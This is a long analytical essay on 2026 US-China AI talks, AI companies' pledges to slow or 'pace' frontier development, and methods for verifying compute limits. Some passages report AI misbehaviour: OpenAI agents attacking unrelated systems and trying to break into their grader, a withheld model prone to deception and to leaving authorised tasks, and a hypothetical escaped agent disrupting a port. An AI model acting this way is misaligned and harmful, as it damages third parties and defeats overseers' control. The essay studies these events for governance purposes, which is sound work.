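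The two governments then published separate accounts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). According to both, the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A short statement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both plans.

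The United States and China differ on what to call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "Super Intelligence", or SI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use his term (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), but the Chinese text refers to an "AI Dialogue" throughout. The difference matters little now, but it could cause trouble later. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while the US government now uses "Super Intelligence" for any AI. A future promise never to let SI make some decision might therefore cover even a spreadsheet program with a chatbot in it, or only a machine that doesn't exist yet.

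The rest of the summit was mainly about trade. China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, the two sides planned to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and an American zoo was to receive two pandas (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). They also extended their trade truce by two months.

### What an incident channel could do

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test system and starts shutting down computers at a Chinese port. Chinese officials see an attack coming from the United States and suspect the US military. If American officials call within the hour, explain what happened and share a way to stop the agent, China may not retaliate. In RAND's exercise with a rogue AI, the players' greatest difficulty was not knowing whom to blame, and a channel for such calls addresses that problem.

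A direct channel between rival governments helps much less against cheating, because a government that secretly broke an agreement would not use the channel to admit it. In the two-developer game, a channel hardly raises the chance of catching a cheat, and it limits neither country's AI.

It is uncertain whether this channel would work even for accidents. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes it as so far just an open line between Bessent and He, with no permanent technical staff. Public statements did not explain who would run it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). One side may also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to call him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

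Yang's more basic objection is that the Cold War hotline is the wrong model. A handful of states own nuclear weapons and keep them in known places under a chain of command, whereas AI models spread across borders more like a disease. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between many companies' models, Chinese models rose from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. A dangerous fault in one of them could appear in dozens of countries at once, and two leaders connected by a hotline would be poorly placed to notice it. Yang would prefer an early-warning system. That seems right for faults and misuse, though a crisis between two armies would still call for something like the hotline.

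### What came of it in November

Bessent said on 10 November that the United States wanted the next round to result in the countries sharing methods for testing advanced models before release and setting up the direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He said they would keep competing. Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

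Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Xi called for closer coordination on the risks of AI. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", a phrase that doesn't commit either country to anything specific.

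Bessent reported the most specific result, saying on American television the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026) does not mention this agreement, but includes a more general statement by Xi that AI should always remain under human control.

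| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September, as the "SI Dialogue" | Agreed in September, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| The name "Super Intelligence" | Agreed in September | Official text keeps "AI" |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Expected, according to Bessent | Only a general call for coordination |
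| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Only a general call for human control |

The first two rows are safe to treat as agreements, because both governments described them in nearly the same words. The last row may be one too, since Xi had already accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons and China may have left it out only because its report was short. But even Bessent's version is loose. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. The word "involved" is also broad enough to cover both an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by a machine and one who spends a day checking it.

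The talks have at least continued. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe. She said strong joint action is very difficult, however, because each values AI for global competition, and nothing in the November meeting suggests otherwise.

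### Rules for autonomous weapons

Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. They had discussed the subject for 13 years. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted five years and a non-binding result, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

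The draft is progress because it gives governments something to accept or reject. It also shows how slowly a forum of this size can move, since most states were ready much earlier. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on the subject, with Russia among the three against. The delay comes from the states that build the weapons, and an agreement without them would restrain few of the weapons that matter.

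### Why each side distrusts the other

American officials think China steals AI technology that it can't build itself. According to Axios, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a 2026 White House memo of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal frontier AI from American companies. Bessent says that people are using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Some Americans also fear what a one-party state would do with the most powerful AI, even if the state had developed it without stealing.

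Chinese officials think the United States is using safety as an excuse to hold China back. They accuse it of seeking a monopoly on AI (ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026)). In September, Anthropic's Amodei called for a slowdown that would need China's cooperation and, in the same essay, for continued limits on China's chips. The state-run Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". To Beijing, it looks like an American company asking China to slow down while the United States is already holding it back. Trump also keeps saying that whoever leads in AI wins, which gives China little reason to expect restraint from him.

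The chip controls are central to the quarrel. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. By late 2026 the best chip that Chinese firms could buy, with a licence, was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent calls second-tier. The November rules also cover data centres outside China where Chinese firms rent computing power. These controls probably slow Chinese developers, and they give Washington leverage in negotiations. But Bessent notes that China is ordering few H200s because it is trying to build its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. If it succeeds, the United States will lose that leverage, and inspectors will find it harder to count the world's AI chips because more suppliers will make them.

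Some Chinese officials seem to take the danger seriously. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

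The essay in *Qiushi* does not commit the Chinese government to a policy, and a government that is behind in a race has an obvious interest in persuading the country in the lead to stop. But *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, which would make it an odd place to publish an essay meant to deceive Americans. Restraint in a stag hunt depends on trust, so the essay is modestly good news if American officials read it and believe it.

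### Three strategies

**One approach is to keep the lead and bargain from strength.** Bessent argues that the best defence against Chinese AI is for American companies to stay ahead, and Amodei wants to combine chip limits with talks. A country with a year's lead, unlike one with a week's, could use some of that time for safety work without falling behind, and it would have more to offer in a negotiation.

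The main objection is that the weaker side may refuse the bargain, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. Trying to stay ahead also speeds up the race and pushes China to try harder. Salib favours a deal that would not keep China behind. This could work, but the leading country would have to give up part of an advantage it has spent years and a great deal of money building, which politicians are rarely willing to do.

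*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they could not risk it succeeding or losing control of the AI. They could start with spying, move on to covert interference with a model's training and cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Each state would know this, so none would make the attempt. The paper argues that the major powers are already roughly in this position and should make it more stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and agreeing on what would provoke an attack.

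The idea is attractive because it doesn't require trust. Its main weakness is that a bid for dominance is much harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Suppose that 10 of 100 large projects are bids for dominance, and that spies correctly identify 90% of those bids but wrongly accuse 10% of the other projects. They will report nine real bids and nine innocent projects. A state that attacked every project on the list would be wrong half the time, and each mistake could start a war. If it waited until it was sure, it might be too late. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have replied that nuclear powers have lived with unclear red lines for decades. That is true, but those powers were usually threatening to retaliate, whereas here they would have to strike first.

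The two countries could agree on **mutual limits**, such as capping the size of training runs or ruling out some kinds of AI research. In theory this is the least demanding way to be safe, since neither has to win the race or bomb anything, and game theory suggests that limits can be in each country's own interest if racing is dangerous enough. None of the agreements the two governments reached in 2026 sets such limits. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks a formal agreement may be close to impossible for now, but that the presidents could make room for later steps just by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries (ABC News).

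The main objection to limits agreed between two countries is that neither could be sure the other was complying, and one that cheated might gain a lasting advantage. How much inspectors could reduce this uncertainty depends as much on technology as on politics. The limits would also eventually have to cover other countries, since a third country could build what the first two had agreed not to.

A government could combine these strategies up to a point. Treaties with penalties have a better record than treaties without them, and the threat of sabotage could be the penalty that enforces a limit on training. But hiding data centres to protect them from sabotage makes it hard to show inspectors what is in them, and letting inspectors in reveals their locations to a rival.

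## What AI companies have done to slow down together

AI companies can agree to slow down without waiting for governments. In January 2026 Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer to slow down if their rivals did too, and by mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all said publicly that AI development should slow. But the companies made no binding agreement to limit how fast AI improves, so 2026 is more a test of whether rivals will hold back out of goodwill than of whether they can keep an agreement.

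### The calls of June and July

In a June article on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause frontier AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. It kept developing models. The article came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and not long after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained of a "hype train". The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) called it convenient that a pause would stop Anthropic's competitors while Anthropic kept earning billions in revenue.

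The suspicion is reasonable, but the article can't confirm or refute it, because a company would ask for a pause whether it was afraid or acting strategically. The sacrifices a company makes are better evidence of what it believes than its request for a pause.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers (Axios counted slightly more) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. *Pacing the Frontier* said that leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

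The signatories made no promises about their own work. But in a stag hunt, each side holds back only if it expects the other to, and a public statement can help create that expectation. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

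### Amodei's plan

That summer a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treated the incident as a warning to every company, since Anthropic and others had had milder ones. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. His other reason for slowing down was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The essay, published on 12 September, set out three steps:

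1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

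Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. By this argument, someone who once opposed a pause might now want to slow down, but the extra time is valuable only if companies use it for safety work.

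Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the first step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed that development should slow. This was quick progress for rivals who rarely agree. But the only step Altman specifically promised to copy was the first, which lets outsiders watch a company's work without requiring the company to slow down.

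Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." That is plausible if its rivals slow as well, but a country with a lead of a few months could lose that lead if it slowed alone.

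### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six business leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

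- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that stop them hacking into systems;
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

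The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements but leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

These measures are sensible, and a company that followed them might catch a dangerous model sooner. But none of the accord's four layers limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

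At its annual developer event on the same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. While Altman was speaking, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### The model OpenAI held back

The day before the signing, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was prone to deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised. Altman and Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at "a real competitive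 cost" (The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026)). Altman also postponed OpenAI's public share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

This pause is the best evidence from 2026 that a frontier developer will give something up. OpenAI didn't wait for a law or for a rival to go first. But a company that cared nothing about the race might have done the same, because a model that deceives its customers is a bad product and one that breaks into other people's computers invites lawsuits. OpenAI is also the source for what it gave up by pausing. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the planned autumn release came about a month late.

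A harder test of restraint would be whether a company held back a model that had passed its safety checks and would make a lot of money, just because the model was so capable that releasing it, or using it for research, would speed up the race.

### Agreed limits and how to measure them

In late November OpenAI proposed something closer to an actual slowdown. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wanted the industry to adopt shared limits, measured by perplexity. On 30 November Altman and Brockman followed with an essay proposing limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people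 became more capable.

They also gave a reason for having limits, which Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*: even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Most arguments for slowing down rest on the danger that AI will not do what its makers intend. This one would apply even if AI did what they intended, and it is close to the worry about gradual disempowerment.

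Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A model that is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between three equally likely options has a perplexity of 3, and better models score lower. OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of their training. It reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Its models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A limit on perplexity would therefore have to be precise, because a small change in a model's score can accompany a very large change in its abilities.

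Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that each company measures perplexity on its own code, so the numbers aren't comparable. If one company's code is more repetitive than another's, its model will get a better score without being more capable.

Kaplan's other, more serious objection is that perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. Developers then improve the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. If companies agreed to cap only pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. His example is two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. A cap based on perplexity would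 have treated these two very different models as equals.

This is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, but not against limits. Companies could cap several measures at once, or cap the computing power they use for both stages. It is encouraging that two rivals were publishing data and arguing about how to measure a limit, because at least one of them probably took the idea seriously. But by early December they had not agreed on a measure or where to set the limit. The Rupture Brief points out that Altman and Brockman's essay also named nobody outside the companies to check compliance.

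### Fourteen days

Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on the same day as Altman and Brockman. It proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He uses "full" to mean that AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.

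The speed limit would be a waiting period before a company could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable.

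A wait of this kind delays research by much less than the length of the wait, because the company can keep using its older models. If those models already make research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and a new model would raise that to 2 times, the company would do 25.2 days' worth of unaided research in 14 days instead of 28. The new model would make up the missing 2.8 days' worth in 1.4 days, which is the total delay. On the same assumptions, a 90-day wait would set the company back by nine days.

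The wait delays research more when the new model is a bigger leap, so it slows research most when progress is fastest. If the new model raised the speed of research from 2 to 4, a 14-day wait would delay research by seven days and a 90-day wait by 45. The 14-day wait does very little to slow the race, but it could be worth having as a safety check, because even a short wait might give evaluators a chance to notice that a model was deceptive before it began working on its successor.

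The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would then delay that point by 84 days. He calls this calculation optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during the waits. With the figures of 1.8 and 2, the delay would be about eight days.

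### How fast Anthropic was moving

While Amodei was calling for a slowdown, METR was studying how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

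The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score has risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. An estimate of 1.9 would mean that the score now rises 1.9 times as fast, for example by 19 points a year instead of 10.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
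| METR's main estimate, which includes unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier estimate, before Anthropic's newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Range across different ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI itself caused about 80% of it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

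According to METR, Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, said it cut most of METR's best evidence to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is fair, because publishing methods for faster research would make it harder to slow the race. But the cuts leave the public having to trust METR on the strongest evidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

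*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just below 2, and it thought a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it gave readers little sense of how close the company was to its own threshold of 2.

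Anthropic uses that line to decide when AI research has become fast enough to need extra caution. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When a company both sets a limit for itself and judges whether it has reached it, it will tend to decide close calls in its own favour, even if everybody involved is honest.

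The acceleration METR found began about a year before Amodei's September essay, and only the last seven weeks of METR's work came after it. Although AP (2026) set the finding beside the calls for a slowdown, it would therefore be unfair to conclude that Anthropic promised to slow down and then sped up. METR's report gives a baseline for measuring any later slowdown.

### New models every few weeks

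Releases did not slow noticeably in the autumn. On 18 November, Google released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new leading models that month. OpenAI says its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, which is probably true given what happened to GPT-6.1 Astra.

Release dates are a poor measure of how fast AI companies are advancing, though. A company can turn one advance into several products, or keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. The acceleration in METR's data is clearest when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Slower releases could make outsiders think progress has slowed when it hasn't. Holding back a model protects the public from misuse, but it slows research only if the company also limits how its own staff use the model.

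AI companies have a financial incentive not to slow down. When Anthropic signed the White House accord, it was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that might exceed $2 trillion. According to Basu, the company warned investors in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning may be sincere, but investors who buy at that price will expect fast growth.

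### Whether one company should stop

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He calls this "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 is not much use and the driver should stop the car. People worried about AI spent much of November arguing about SURA, after the essay *Against SURA* opposed it and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defended it in replies.

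Amodei considers stopping both infeasible and undesirable. He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The dispute is partly about how dangerous AI is and partly about what would happen after one company stopped. If its rivals were a few months behind and carried on, the company would have delayed AI by only a few months and lost its influence over how they proceeded. The delay might last years if the shock led governments to restrain everyone. No company has tried stopping, and the race models give little guidance because they leave out public opinion.

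Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to let the companies they turned down know. Altman's promise to let in outside evaluators shows that such copying can happen. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to race too, and that even its own safety standards are "woefully inadequate". Anthropic probably pushes its rivals both to adopt careful practices and to race, and in 2026 they copied the practices that did little to slow them down.

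### Self-regulation and competition law

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the matter to companies at all. He believes Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and was not worried enough to delay its sale of shares. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power because governments require them and can impose fines. Evaluators without that backing might end up more like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. He also argues that regulators could do more under existing law.

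METR's work at Anthropic is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument. The evaluators published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic and told readers how much the company had redacted. But they needed Anthropic's permission to be there, and Anthropic controlled much of what they could publish. Karpf also wrote before Amodei's second essay, which asks for binding rules. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply with that law. Those are odd requests from someone who only wants the industry to regulate itself, though a company can support a strict law while expecting that it won't pass soon.

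Competition law, or antitrust law, is a further obstacle. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, because customers then pay more or get worse products. A promise among AI companies to hold back better models could look like such an agreement. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman says OpenAI doesn't need legislation or an antitrust exemption before it works on safety.

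They can both be right. A company can delay its own model or publish its safety methods without asking anyone, and the president's signature on the accord probably lowers the legal risk of the companies' meetings on standards. The risk is greatest for an agreement on speed or capability, which would also slow the race most. A government could remove that risk by exempting such an agreement or imposing the same limit on every company. Until it does, a company that doesn't want to slow down can blame the law, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the law is the real reason.

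### What would count as slowing down

The most direct sign of a slowdown would be slower growth in capabilities, measured on unreleased models as well as public ones. If METR repeated its assessment in 2027 and its estimate had dropped from 1.9 to near 1, that would be a real change. The length of tasks that AI can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth in a year. If the doubling time were twice as long, the length would grow about threefold.

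A drop in the pace of progress at one company would not be enough to show that companies had slowed down together, because its rivals might have overtaken it. So far METR has made this kind of assessment only at Anthropic, and the same measurement at OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would be more informative than another joint statement. It would also help to know why progress had slowed, because a shortage of chips or a failed training run would lower the figure even if no company had chosen to slow down.

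Under Amodei's definition of pacing, companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. Pacing could therefore also succeed without a slowdown, if safety research sped up enough to match fast-growing capabilities. But then a company that hadn't slowed at all could claim to be pacing itself, so someone outside the company would need to judge whether safety had kept up.

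The 14-day wait is a modest early test. Any developer could adopt it for its next model without negotiating with anyone, and would lose perhaps a few days. If OpenAI or Google did so, at least two rivals would be accepting the same restriction on their research, and they could then try a 60-day wait.

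## Whether an agreement to slow AI could be checked

If Google promised to keep its next model out of AI research for 14 days, Anthropic could not tell whether Google had kept the promise. The United States and China would have the same problem if they agreed to train smaller models. Since about 2023, engineers and policy researchers have been studying verification, or checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. They have good methods for finding a large data centre, but learning what its chips are doing is much harder, especially without also learning the owner's secrets.

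### What an agreement might limit

| Limit on | Example | How easily outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | No training run above a set number of calculations | Fairly easily for very large runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity |
| Capability | No model that scores above a set level on agreed tests | Only with access to unreleased models, and tests can miss things a model can do |
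| Use of AI in AI research | A wait before a new model helps build the next one | Hardly at all without people or instruments inside the company |
| Release | No public launch before safety tests | Easily, though the company could still use the model privately |

A rule on releasing models would be the easiest to check but would do little to slow the race, so most detailed proposals limit computing power instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban another model like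 it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a milder treaty, which would require audits of developers above a threshold and let a network of public safety institutes pause their work.

Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even rules that don't mention computing power depend on measuring it. A company's promise to delay using a new model in research is hard to check if the company has computers that nobody is monitoring, because it could run the model on them.

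Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the job into four claims that a checker has to confirm:

- the owners of large data centres have reported truthfully what their chips did;
- the reported work was within the rules;
- the known data centres did no large unreported jobs;
- there are no large unknown data centres.

Someone who wants to cheat will do it where the checks are weakest, so even perfect satellites would be of little use if nobody could see inside the buildings they found.

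### The size of a training run

Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that a two-year training run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts of electricity, as much as 26,000 American homes use. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that most of these studies use as a unit. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest runs of 2025, took roughly half that many operations. Companies keep the figures for their newest models private, but those runs are probably larger.

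A frontier developer would not wait two years. Finishing in three months would take eight times as many chips, or 160,000 H100s, and 256 megawatts of power. The most efficient newer chips Parshall considers would cut the power to about 150 megawatts. A real run would need more chips, because the calculation assumes they never stop working.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site for the three-month run would use at least 15 times that much power. It would also need power lines, building crews and a willing chip supplier. The slower run would use only 32 megawatts, which might not stand out at an industrial site that already uses a lot of electricity. Parshall counts only about fifty such sites in the United States, so inspectors could visit all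 of them.

MIRI's treaty would let people keep small sites of up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, without registering them. At a typical 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. One such group is therefore not much of a threat, but many working together could be. Each group uses about as much power as 20 homes, day and night. Constant use is unusual, because most businesses use much less when they are closed, and electricity companies already look for patterns like this. In British Columbia, the main supplier used meters along its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing power at sites of about the same size, and cut the thefts by more than 80%.

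But about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use at least that much power on average, so a search would depend on detailed meter data, which raises privacy problems. In many of Parshall's scenarios it would also take about as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency carries out, some 30,000 a year. The method seems best suited to a government looking for private offenders at home, because a government running its own secret project would not hand over accurate meter readings.

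### Tracking the chips

A chip registry would track every advanced chip from the factory to its data centre. This is fairly practical because few companies make the essential parts. Only three, for instance, make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track new chips this way and could halt production as a last resort.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it can't identify. It has located the data centres that hold 15% of all the chips. It looked only for large data centres, though, and intelligence agencies could presumably do better. Export records help, but they show only where a chip was meant to go.

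A registry would have to be very nearly complete, because missing one per cent of the world's stock would leave out about 200,000 chips, more than the three-month run would need.

### What the chips are doing

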